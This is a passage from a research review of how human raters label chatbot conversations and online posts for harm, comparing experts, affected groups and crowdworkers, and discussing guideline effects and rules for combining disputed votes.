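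The results are also difficult to compare across countries. IMDA recommends consulting people in each country so that the threshold for "harmful" fits local expectations. If two countries use different thresholds, a model can appear more biased in one of them even if its replies are no worse. Language further complicates the comparison. For example, a model may produce more stereotypes in Thai than in English because it has learned from less Thai text. Having raters from both countries judge the same replies, and giving bilingual raters both the original and a translation, would help separate the model's behaviour from the raters' standards.

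## Experts, targeted groups and crowdworkers compared

Singapore's exercise used specialists in each country's language and culture because outsiders may not recognise a local stereotype. Local raters can also lack knowledge that a task needs, since most people have never read a chatbot company's safety policy, used a wheelchair or treated a suicidal patient. Several studies have compared people who have done these things with ordinary crowdworkers, or with each other.

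### Google's policy experts and the DICES crowd

Each conversation in DICES-350 has a gold label from Google's in-house safety experts and ratings from a large crowd. Aroyo and colleagues found that the gold label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations (about 105), while the reverse happened on only 4% (about 14).

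The researchers aimed for a sample in which half the conversations were unsafe. If half of the gold labels were "unsafe", the crowdworkers rated as safe 60% of the conversations that the experts flagged, and kappa between crowdworkers and experts was about 0.32. This happened even though a single "yes" was enough to make a rater's verdict unsafe.

One explanation is that the experts were applying company policy, which they knew well because they also write the guidelines for raters. For example, the policy discourages the chatbot from engaging in controversial topics, but a crowdworker might see nothing wrong with a bland reply about an election. However, only about 14% of the conversations were about politics, so political caution could explain at most about 14 of the 30 percentage points.

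The crowd may also have missed subtle harms, such as a reply that politely accepts a racist premise. Or the crowd and the experts may have seen the same harm but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count. Google's experts rated about a fifth of the conversations as only "debatable" in their degree of harm.

Majority voting probably explains some of the gap too. A third of all individual verdicts were "unsafe". If the crowd's majority flagged 24% of conversations, as the figures above imply, and about 65% of raters voted "unsafe" on those, then an average of about 23% voted "unsafe" on the conversations the majority passed. That share was probably higher where the expert disagreed with the crowd, so the expert may have sided with a large minority rather than noticed something everyone else missed.

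The released data could help decide between these explanations. Each gold label comes with the expert's reason, so a researcher could read the 105 reasons and count how many cite a company rule and how many cite a harm to someone. The individual ratings would show how many crowdworkers agreed with the expert each time.

The gold labels don't show how much experts disagree with one another. One expert assigned each label, and a pool of five then verified it. People who check a colleague's answer may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

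### Activists who flagged less than the crowd

An older study, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), got the opposite result. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and crowdworkers on CrowdFlower then labelled the same tweets. The activists found hate speech in about 15% of the tweets, compared with 26% for the crowd's majority vote. Agreement between the activists and the majority vote, measured by kappa, was 0.34 overall and 0.70 on tweets where the crowd was unanimous.

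The activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, while the crowdworkers had to label every tweet they saw. Waseem also treated all the activists as one rater to protect their privacy, so we can't tell from the study whether they agreed with each other.

Waseem reports that classifiers trained on the activists' labels scored up to 91.6, while those trained on the crowd's scored up to 86.5. This is weak evidence that the activists' labels were more accurate, because each classifier was tested against labels from the same group whose labels it was trained on. The activists also chose "neither" more often, which makes their labels easier to predict. A baseline that seems to have labelled everything "neither" scored 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the crowd's, a wider gap than the one between the trained classifiers.

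Experts are therefore not always stricter than crowds. Waseem's activists used a narrow definition, with a set of tests for two kinds of hate speech, which gave them reasons to clear a rude tweet. Google's experts used a broader policy that also covered politics, misinformation and brand promotion, which gave them reasons to flag a reply that looked harmless.

### Raters from the groups under attack

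Members of a group may recognise insults that outsiders miss, or know that an offensive-sounding word is normal among friends. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether such knowledge changes ratings. They formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither.

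The differences were small. The table shows each group's odds of giving a label, relative to the control pool. (The paper gives the comparison the other way round.)

| Label | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

If the control pool called 10% of comments identity attacks, an odds ratio of 1.10 would mean that LGBTQ raters called about 11% identity attacks. Statistical significance means little with 382,500 sets of ratings, especially because the regression doesn't appear to include a term for the individual rater.

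These averages also hide disagreements about individual comments. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Among comments where the African American and control pools differed this much, the control pool called 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. Raters in the control pool may have been reacting to language that African American raters found harmless.

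But with only five ratings per pool, average ratings can differ considerably by chance. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the averages of two five-person panels from the same population would differ by at least a point about 8% of the time. Goyal and colleagues didn't compare two control panels, so it is unclear how much of the 12% depends on identity. They stress that 71% of the strongly disputed comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no difference between pools. But the sample was designed so that two-thirds of all comments mentioned one of the two groups, which makes 71% only slightly above average.

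The screening may also have made the pools more alike. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of 50 test questions, and the recruiting company chose the people with the highest scores. The test excluded ambiguous comments about the two groups, but it could still have screened out people with an unusual idea of toxicity.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chatbots in *STAR*, which describes a red-teaming method developed at Google DeepMind. Attackers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, and some had instructions to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Normally, only members of the targeted group rated these conversations, but the researchers also had outsiders rate some of them for comparison.

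Members of the attacked group said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference. The paper gives two combined rates for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Both are inconsistent with the separate rates, which are each 41% and so must combine to 41%. The nine-point gap for hate speech is the clearest result, but only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both groups, so much of the comparison is between different conversations.

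Raters' written reasons give a better idea of what insiders knew. Insiders objected more often when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or praised it with a stereotype. Outsiders objected more often when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and they more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to judge a conversation harmless. Outsiders may therefore judge by visible signs of good behaviour, which a chatbot can display while still repeating a stereotype.

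### Disabled raters on ableist comments

The gap was wider in a study of disability, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 comments that were hostile or patronising towards disabled people and 25 that were not. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate up to ten comments each, and compared the scores with those of AI systems available in 2024.

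| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments (1 to 10) | Toxicity of other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 |
| Four language models | 5.32 to 6.91 | 1.92 to 3.06 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | 1.34 to 2.21 |

The two groups gave almost the same scores to comments that weren't ableist, so disabled people weren't simply harsher raters. They seem to have recognised something specific to the ableist comments. Many of the comments that language models underrated were compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Their knowledge also sometimes led them to give lower scores than the models. Claude gave 6.6 for ableism to a comment warning readers that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled raters gave it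 1.33.

A model's average score can be similar to that of human raters even if it ranks the comments differently. Gemini gave ableist comments the lowest toxicity scores of the four language models, but it ranked them most like disabled raters did, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4's average was closer to theirs, but its correlation was only 0.36. If a model scores everything too low, a developer can correct for this by lowering the cutoff, but that won't help if the model ranks the comments in the wrong order.

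How the researchers found comments probably widened the gap between disabled and non-disabled raters. They searched partly for posts in which disabled people had called out ableist speech, so the sample over-represents remarks that some disabled people had already found offensive. Scores for individual comments are also rough, because each had only six or seven disabled raters on average.

### Weapons and drugs

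Crowdworkers may lack the technical knowledge to judge some harms. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could judge instructions for making weapons or drugs. A rater who knows no chemistry can see that an answer is about explosives, but can't tell a working recipe from a useless one. Adding more crowdworkers won't help, because they are likely to make the same mistake. They may even agree closely, if they all flag anything that mentions a dangerous chemical.

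Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals rate conversations on medical topics and fact-checkers rate those on questions of public interest. They don't report how generalists rated the same conversations, so their study can't show how often the specialists' knowledge changed a rating.

### Clinicians rating replies to people in distress

Specialists also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

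These figures include chance agreement. If half the replies were undesirable, the figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.42 to 0.54, or about 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" and doesn't give the mix of labels behind these figures.

Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026). After training together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbots on eight five-point scales, including severity of harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

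The lowest value was for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a reply had to remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional to get a high score. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. The disagreement also seems to come from an ambiguous rule, as in the cannabis example. A rubric that stated whether a reminder was necessary would probably have brought the scores closer together, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about what chatbots should do.

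The ratings of harm are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about the scale. Its methods section says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but its results section says that a higher score means more harm. The psychiatrist who gave so many 2s averaged above 4.7 for both the severity and the likelihood of harm. This person saw very little danger in the replies if 5 is the best score, but grave danger in almost all of them if a higher score means more harm. The paper relies on the second reading when it describes the psychiatrist as consistently strict.

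This psychiatrist's harm scores were bunched at one end of the scale, which tends to lower the correlation. This correlation also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. That difference matters if a developer applies a fixed cutoff to the scores, but much less if it asks raters which of two replies is better, because a strict rater is strict about both.

According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, but the paper's table shows slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores typically lay 0.60 points from their average on suicide and 0.46 points on attention-deficit disorder, the least disputed topic. The difference is only 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26. Picking two topics from near the top and bottom of a list of ten also makes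 it more likely that the difference arose by chance.

Other clinicians have agreed well when rating how chatbots respond to suicidal users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested VERA-MH, an open-source method for evaluating these responses. Three clinicians rated each simulated conversation on five aspects of safety, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82. Agreement had been lower in an earlier round with 15 clinicians. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), their ratings matched 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it had taken appropriate action.

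Those percentages aren't directly comparable with 0.77, and the conversations had changed between the rounds, so the improvement can't all be credited to a better method. The task may still explain much of the contrast with the three psychiatrists. Clinicians can check whether a chatbot asks about suicidal plans during a conversation, while judging empathy in a single reply depends more on personal taste. The 0.77 also pools five aspects of safety, which can raise agreement if chatbots did much better on some than on others. Agreement on single aspects varied and was less certain.

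Training doesn't always resolve disagreement among experts. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescents' mental health, ten clinicians had two training sessions but still found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety. They concluded that the truth about clinical safety can be "quite subjective".

### The costs of specialised pools

Using members of targeted groups as raters means paying people to read attacks on their own groups. Goyal and colleagues limited this burden by including no more than 30% of comments that an automated filter rated as probably toxic, and they offered raters a chatroom for support. The limit also kept many of the harshest comments out, so the study may have missed larger differences between the rater pools.

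Narrower groups are harder to recruit. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted, even though they matched raters only on race and gender. They knew which raters to ask because STAR's instructions to attackers named the target group. A developer sorting real conversations must first notice that a remark concerns a group. Developers are most likely to miss the indirect allusions that members of the group are best at spotting, and so send them to the wrong raters.

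Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) reports that disabled people in India gave comments a higher average toxicity score than disabled people in the United States did (7.13 versus 6.55), yet the Indian participants saw some comments as sincere encouragement. A panel of disabled American raters could therefore judge some remarks too leniently for Indian users and others too strictly.

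Specialists are scarce and expensive, which is one reason the psychiatric study had only three. Specialists also have biases. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with White Americans.

Using experts' labels to grade other raters can make disagreement look like error. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports that workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected their accuracy in labelling misogynistic tweets. It measured accuracy as agreement with experts, so a worker who didn't share the experts' view of misogyny would count as wrong. The same results could equally mean that people's politics affect what they call misogyny.

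In DICES-350, the crowd's majority label matched the experts' gold label 66% of the time, a figure that could be used to score either group against the other. Scoring the crowd against the experts is useful to a company that wants to know whether raters will follow its policy. It can't show whether the policy is right, because the experts who set the gold labels also wrote the guidelines. A few harms can be checked independently. A chemist can find out whether a recipe would work without consulting a policy, but there is no comparable test of whether a compliment is demeaning.

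## Experiments that change the instructions, training or context given to raters

Comparing Google's experts with its crowdworkers can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the task, because the experts also knew the company's policy far better. To separate the two, researchers have to change the task by rewording the question, training the raters or giving them more context. Most studies that do this use social media posts, not chatbot conversations.

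### Raters' own views or someone else's rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a team should decide before labelling starts whether it wants raters to give their opinions or apply a rule. In own-view labelling, which they call descriptive, raters say what they think of a text, so the dataset works like a survey. This suits research on opinions. In rule-based labelling, which they call prescriptive, raters follow guidelines that set out one view, whether or not they share it. This suits a company with a policy to enforce.

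When raters apply a rule, disagreement shows that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the team can fix either problem. When raters give their own views, disagreement may be a difference of opinion or a mistake, so a low kappa doesn't show that the data is bad.

Labels that record raters' own views represent a population only if many of its members label each item. Labels based on a written rule depend on its author, who may ignore the people it affects. No rule covers every case, so raters still sometimes use their own judgment. But a written rule at least lets outsiders see which view the data reflects and object to it.

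Some datasets fall between the two approaches. Of the 11 datasets on hate speech and abuse that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, two didn't clearly follow either. One of these gave raters 11 detailed criteria, but they included open ones, such as whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. Anthropic gave its red-team crowdworkers no definition of harm, so their labels come close to recording each worker's own view, but the company used them to train a reward model that applies one standard to everyone.

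### The same posts under three sets of instructions

To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in Britain into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers had picked tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
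|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Rule with full guidelines | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Rule with short definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it | 72.50% | 0.15 |

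Full guidelines cut the average disagreement between two raters from 26% of tweets to 6%. The mix of labels was too similar across the groups to explain the jump in kappa. The less common label's share of answers, calculated from the figures, was about 20% in the own-view group, 17% with full guidelines and 20% with the short definition.

The short definition didn't help, and raters who had it disagreed about much the same tweets as raters giving their own views. Similarly, across countries, Davani and colleagues' brief definition of offensive language narrowed regional differences only slightly.

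The guidelines may not fully explain the 0.78. That group's instructions also asked raters to disregard their personal feelings, while the short-definition group's instructions, as printed in the paper's appendix, did not. A fourth group given the short definition and the same request would have shown how much the request contributed. It probably didn't account for most of the effect, because raters who set their feelings aside still need shared criteria in order to agree.

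The result also implies that, if the own-view raters were as careful as those with full guidelines, carelessness can explain at most about 6 of their 26 percentage points of disagreement. The rest would come from different opinions or different readings of the tweets. A more ordinary set of tweets would have less disagreement for guidelines to remove, because nobody would dispute many of them.

### Training and revised guidelines

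Other teams have measured agreement before and after training their raters. For *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) had 15 linguists and language-technology specialists label memes about COVID-19 and US politics as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. The raters also said whether each harmful meme targeted an individual, an organisation, a community or society as a whole. They had read the guidelines, but their agreement on a trial set of 200 memes was low. They then discussed their disagreements and labelled the same memes again.

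| Cohen's kappa | First attempt | Same memes after discussion | Main labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, COVID-19 memes | 0.241 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| Harm, US politics memes | 0.271 | 0.711 | 0.675 |
| Target, COVID-19 memes | 0.317 | 0.815 | 0.782 |
| Target, US politics memes | 0.325 | 0.826 | 0.790 |

The second column is weak evidence on its own, because raters could have remembered what the group had decided about each meme. The third is more convincing, because the main labelling covered about 7,100 memes, nearly all new to the raters, and agreement barely fell. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the COVID-19 memes, gives slightly different figures for harm, with agreement rising from 0.295 to 0.695.

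The results for targets suggest that much of the early disagreement came from confusion about the task. Deciding whether a meme is aimed at a politician or a political party has little to do with a rater's values, but kappa for targets started almost as low as kappa for harm and rose just as sharply. Disagreement about harm may still have caused some of the disagreement about targets, since only harmful memes had a target to label.

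Revised guidelines had a smaller effect in *HarmPot* (2024), a project that rated how likely Indian social media posts were to lead to physical violence, on a scale from 0 to 3. Three people labelled each of about 500 posts, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.25. The team then merged overlapping categories, so that race, ethnicity and nationality became "descent", added new categories for grammatical features, and clarified the guidelines. In the next round, agreement was 0.53. Because the team made these changes together, it is unclear which one helped.

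The team then held focus groups about the remaining disagreements and found most of them reasonable. It decided not to press for more agreement, and to publish each rater's labels instead of a single verdict.

Neither study is a randomised trial, so agreement might have risen with practice alone, even if nobody had discussed a meme or rewritten a guideline. To measure the effect of discussion, a team could randomly assign half of its raters to discuss their labels before labelling a second set, and have the other half label the second set without discussion.

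More recent AI safety datasets report similar exercises. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), three experts labelled 50 samples with a kappa of 0.71, then discussed their differences until it reached 0.80. As with PsyGUARD, they stopped only once they reached a target, so the final value was guaranteed. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.74 on samples where three experts had initially chosen three different labels. Their original kappa on those samples must have been negative, so the 0.74 must come from labels they gave later, presumably after discussion.

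*Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of instructions for human evaluation in language research, which found that 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear scale or no advice on edge cases.

### Telling raters who wrote the text

Raters often see a post without knowing anything about its author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, suspected that this leads them to mistake ordinary African American English for abuse. A classifier trained on one widely used dataset flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with White Americans.

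The researchers had three separate groups of crowdworkers rate tweets from a set of 1,351, each with a different version of the task. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which software estimated from its vocabulary, and read that dialect could indicate the author's race. The third group's instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

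| Information given | Could offend someone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The researchers counted "maybe" as half a "yes" in their test, and all the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on what raters themselves found offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes the experiment as evidence that part of the racial bias in these datasets comes from the labelling and not from the tweets. The experiment shows that context lowered ratings, but not that it brought raters closer together, since everyone's ratings could have fallen by the same amount.

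It is also unclear why ratings fell. Workers may have realised that a word is friendly among the people who use it, or they may have worried about seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and 75% of their workers described themselves as White. Looking separately at ratings of real insults written in African American English would help distinguish the two explanations. Those ratings should stay high if workers understood the language better, but would probably fall too if workers wanted to seem unprejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that mentioning race can sometimes strengthen raters' biases instead.

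Raters also need to see the surrounding conversation to judge some comments. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of labels from Google's trained raters, who could see the page on which a comment appeared. Researchers who saw only the comment couldn't judge 15 of the 100 comments that the raters had passed. One of these was "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which might be a threat or a remark about a video game. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of crowdworkers wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for.

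### Assistance from AI

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether a language model could help raters apply Google's policies. For two weeks, raters reviewed comments and other text in which the model had highlighted words that might break a rule. Compared with the same raters' work in the previous two weeks, recall (the share of violations they caught) rose by 9 percentage points, and precision (the share of flagged items that really were violations) rose by 11. The raters took about as long as before.

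This was another before-and-after comparison. The raters had volunteered for the feature, and they reviewed a different set of items in each period, with a little over 500 items in each set. They may have improved through practice, or the second set may have been easier. The study also measured accuracy under Google's policies, so it doesn't show whether raters agreed more with one another.

AI assistance could increase agreement without making labels more accurate. In a separate test, the model's labels differed from those of trained raters on 7.4% of decisions. Researchers, who weren't trained raters, reviewed 400 of these conflicts. Depending on the policy, they agreed with the model in 34% to 49% of cases and with the raters in 43% to 52%. The other cases lacked context. If two raters always deferred to the model on such items, they would always agree with each other but be wrong about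 half the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of this kind of over-reliance, especially if the AI gives raters a persuasive explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a better design for studying it, in which raters use different versions of an AI assistant on items where the AI is less accurate than people. Those experiments concern factual correctness, but a similar trial with harm labels could show whether raters use the assistant's evidence or just copy its answer.

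### Order and fatigue

None of these experiments was designed to test whether labels depend on the order of the items or on how tired the raters are. Röttger and colleagues showed everyone the tweets in the same order, which kept the groups comparable. But if a run of vicious tweets makes the next one seem mild, it would affect every rater similarly and could look like agreement. The *HarmPot* team did limit raters to 200 texts a week, but to protect their mental health.

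Both effects could matter in chatbot datasets, since DICES-350 took each rater nearly 12 hours. A simple test would be to randomly assign raters to see the same conversation early or late in the session.

### Clearer rules or hidden opinions

When agreement rises after training, some researchers conclude that the training clarified the rule, so raters now understand the task the same way. Others, including Aroyo and Welty, suspect that raters still disagree but have learned to keep their own views out of the labels. Kappa can rise by the same amount in both cases, which matters if a company cites a high kappa as evidence that people agree about what is harmful.

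In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, raters were assigned to groups at random, so those given full guidelines would probably have been as divided as the own-view group if asked for their own opinions. The own-view group's kappa of 0.20 is therefore a better guide to how far people agree about hate than the full-guidelines group's 0.78, which measures agreement about what the rule means.

The meme and *HarmPot* studies have no such group. Their teams could have asked each rater, before and after training, whether each item breaks the rule and whether the rater personally finds it harmful. If early disagreements about the rule didn't match raters' personal opinions, they were probably misunderstandings. If they did match, and training ended them while personal opinions still differed, raters had learned to set their opinions aside. If personal opinions converged too, the discussion had either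 changed raters' minds or made them reluctant to dissent.

Another test is to include items that the rule doesn't cover. A clearer rule should increase agreement mainly on the items it does cover. If agreement rises just as much on the items it doesn't cover, raters have probably learned to guess what their colleagues or employer expect.

Raters could also record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two raters call a response unsafe but cite different guidelines, they agree on the verdict but not on what the rule means. If neither can cite a guideline, they are probably relying on their own judgment.

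## Rules for combining disputed safety labels

Detailed guidelines reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it, so a developer who wants one label per conversation still needs a rule for combining the raters' votes. The choice of rule matters most for disputed conversations, where two sensible rules can produce opposite labels from the same votes.

### What each rule does with the same votes

The simplest rules are based on vote counts. Under a k-of-n threshold, an item gets the label "unsafe" if at least k of its n raters choose it. Majority vote sets k just above half of n, which means two of three raters or three of five. The any-unsafe rule sets k at 1, and unanimity sets it at n. A team can also keep only the items on which all raters agree, whether on safe or unsafe.

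Suppose a share p of a large pool would call an item unsafe, and the developer picks three raters at random. The chance of an unsafe label is then:

any-unsafe: 1 − (1 − p)³

majority: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

unanimity: p³

The table applies these formulas to four shares. The lower three are the shares of White raters (36%), all raters (59%) and Black raters (70%) who called the lynching-tree conversation in DICES unsafe. The results use the unrounded shares.

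| Share who would say unsafe | Any-unsafe | Majority | Unanimity | Chance that the three raters split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 14% |
| 36% | 74% | 30% | 5% | 69% |
| 59% | 93% | 63% | 20% | 73% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% | 34% | 64% |

Majority vote widens the gap between the two groups from 34 to 48 percentage points. The any-unsafe rule narrows the gap to 23 points, but only because it flags the conversation most of the time in both groups.

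The any-unsafe rule also gets stricter as raters are added. If 5% of the pool would flag an item, the rule labels it unsafe 14% of the time with three raters, 40% with ten and 95% with 60. A team that hires more raters to be more careful therefore changes its standard, perhaps without meaning to. It could avoid this by labeling an item unsafe only when a fixed share of raters, such as 20%, flag it. With a large panel, the label then depends on whether more than 20% of the pool would flag the item.

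Small errors add up quickly under the any-unsafe rule. A single "yes" makes a DICES-350 verdict unsafe, so three raters who each wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would together flag 38% of otherwise safe conversations.

With an even number of raters, majority vote also needs a rule for ties. Suppose 36% of the pool would flag an item and four people rate it. The item gets an unsafe label 14% of the time if ties count as safe, and 45% of the time if they count as unsafe.

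### Discarding or adjudicating disputed items

Discarding disputed items reduces the share of borderline examples. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts: 600 that 5% of raters would flag, 200 that 95% would flag, and 200 borderline prompts that half would flag. If three people rate each prompt and the team keeps only those with unanimous ratings, it keeps about 736. About 50 of these are borderline, so their share falls from 20% to 7%. With five raters per prompt, it falls to 2%, because a larger panel is less likely to agree by chance.

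The remaining borderline prompts have misleading labels too. About half have a unanimous "safe" label and half a unanimous "unsafe" label, even though the full pool of raters is evenly divided on each one. A safety classifier tested on this data will also score better than it would on the original prompts, because most of the difficult ones are gone.

A team could instead keep the disputed items and mark them "undecided". *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) analyses rules for combining judgments that never contradict any member of the group. Under these rules, the group must remain undecided about a claim that some members accept and others reject. For safety labels, this would preserve the raters' disagreement, but the developer would still have to decide how the chatbot should respond.

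Adjudication gives disputed items a definite label, but the label can depend heavily on one person. If an adjudicator settles every split on the 59% item and thinks such items are unsafe, the chance of an unsafe label is 93%, the same as under the any-unsafe rule. If the adjudicator thinks they are safe, the chance is 20%, the same as under unanimity.

If the extra rater comes from the same pool as the others, adjudication gives the same labels as a three-person majority vote but with fewer ratings. The team asks two people first and a third only if they disagree, which takes an average of about 2.5 ratings for the 59% item and 2.1 for the 5% item.

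### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

The counting rules give every vote the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. Dawid and Skene originally aimed to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

The difficulty is that a team needs the correct labels to find out who is reliable, and needs to know who is reliable to find the correct labels. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each from the other in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), which introduces a dataset of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, sets out the steps:

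1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the votes, for example by majority.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the most likely label for each item, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates fall below a set level or the process has run a set number of times.

With two labels, each rater has two error rates, one for missing harmful items and one for flagging harmless ones. This allows the method to treat an unsafe vote from someone who flags almost everything as weak evidence, while taking a safe vote from the same person seriously. The calculation in step 3 is:

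P(unsafe, given the votes) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

Here π is the estimated share of unsafe items. A is the probability that the raters would vote as they did if the item were unsafe, which the method calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the individual votes. B is the same probability if the item were safe.

For example, suppose half of all items are unsafe. Rater 1 flags 95% of unsafe items and 5% of safe ones. Raters 2 and 3 are barely better than guessing, and each flags 60% of unsafe items and 40% of safe ones. If rater 1 calls an item unsafe and the other two call it safe, A is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and B is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the item is unsafe is about 89%, although the majority called it safe.

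*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority vote when raters make different kinds of errors. But according to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the method assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters make their errors independently. Raters who tire after several hours violate the first assumption. The second fails if three raters all miss an insult because none of them knows the slur, and the method still counts their votes as three separate pieces of evidence.

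Shared errors can make a panel much less informative than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. Human raters may share fewer errors than language models, but the same problem could affect a panel of people with similar backgrounds.

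The method also ignores how difficult each item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. A rater who happens to receive harder items can therefore look less reliable than one who receives easy ones. A later method called GLAD estimates difficulty as well:

P(rater labels the item correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

In GLAD, α is the rater's ability and β measures how easy the item is. For a very hard item, β is close to zero and even an able rater is right only about half the time. The model still assumes that every item has a correct label.

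### How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

That assumption causes trouble when raters disagree about values. Suppose ten people rate 100 chatbot replies, and three of them share a religious faith. All ten consider 40 of the replies unsafe and another 40 safe. The other 20 are jokes about that faith, which the three believers consider unsafe and the other seven consider safe. Each rater also misclicks 5% of the time.

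The method starts with a majority vote, which labels about 40 replies unsafe and about 60 safe, with the jokes among the safe ones. Measured against those labels, the seven wrongly flag 5% of safe replies and the three believers wrongly flag 35%. An unsafe vote from one of the seven therefore multiplies the odds that a reply is unsafe by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, while an unsafe vote from a believer multiplies them by only 0.95 / 0.35, or about 2.7.

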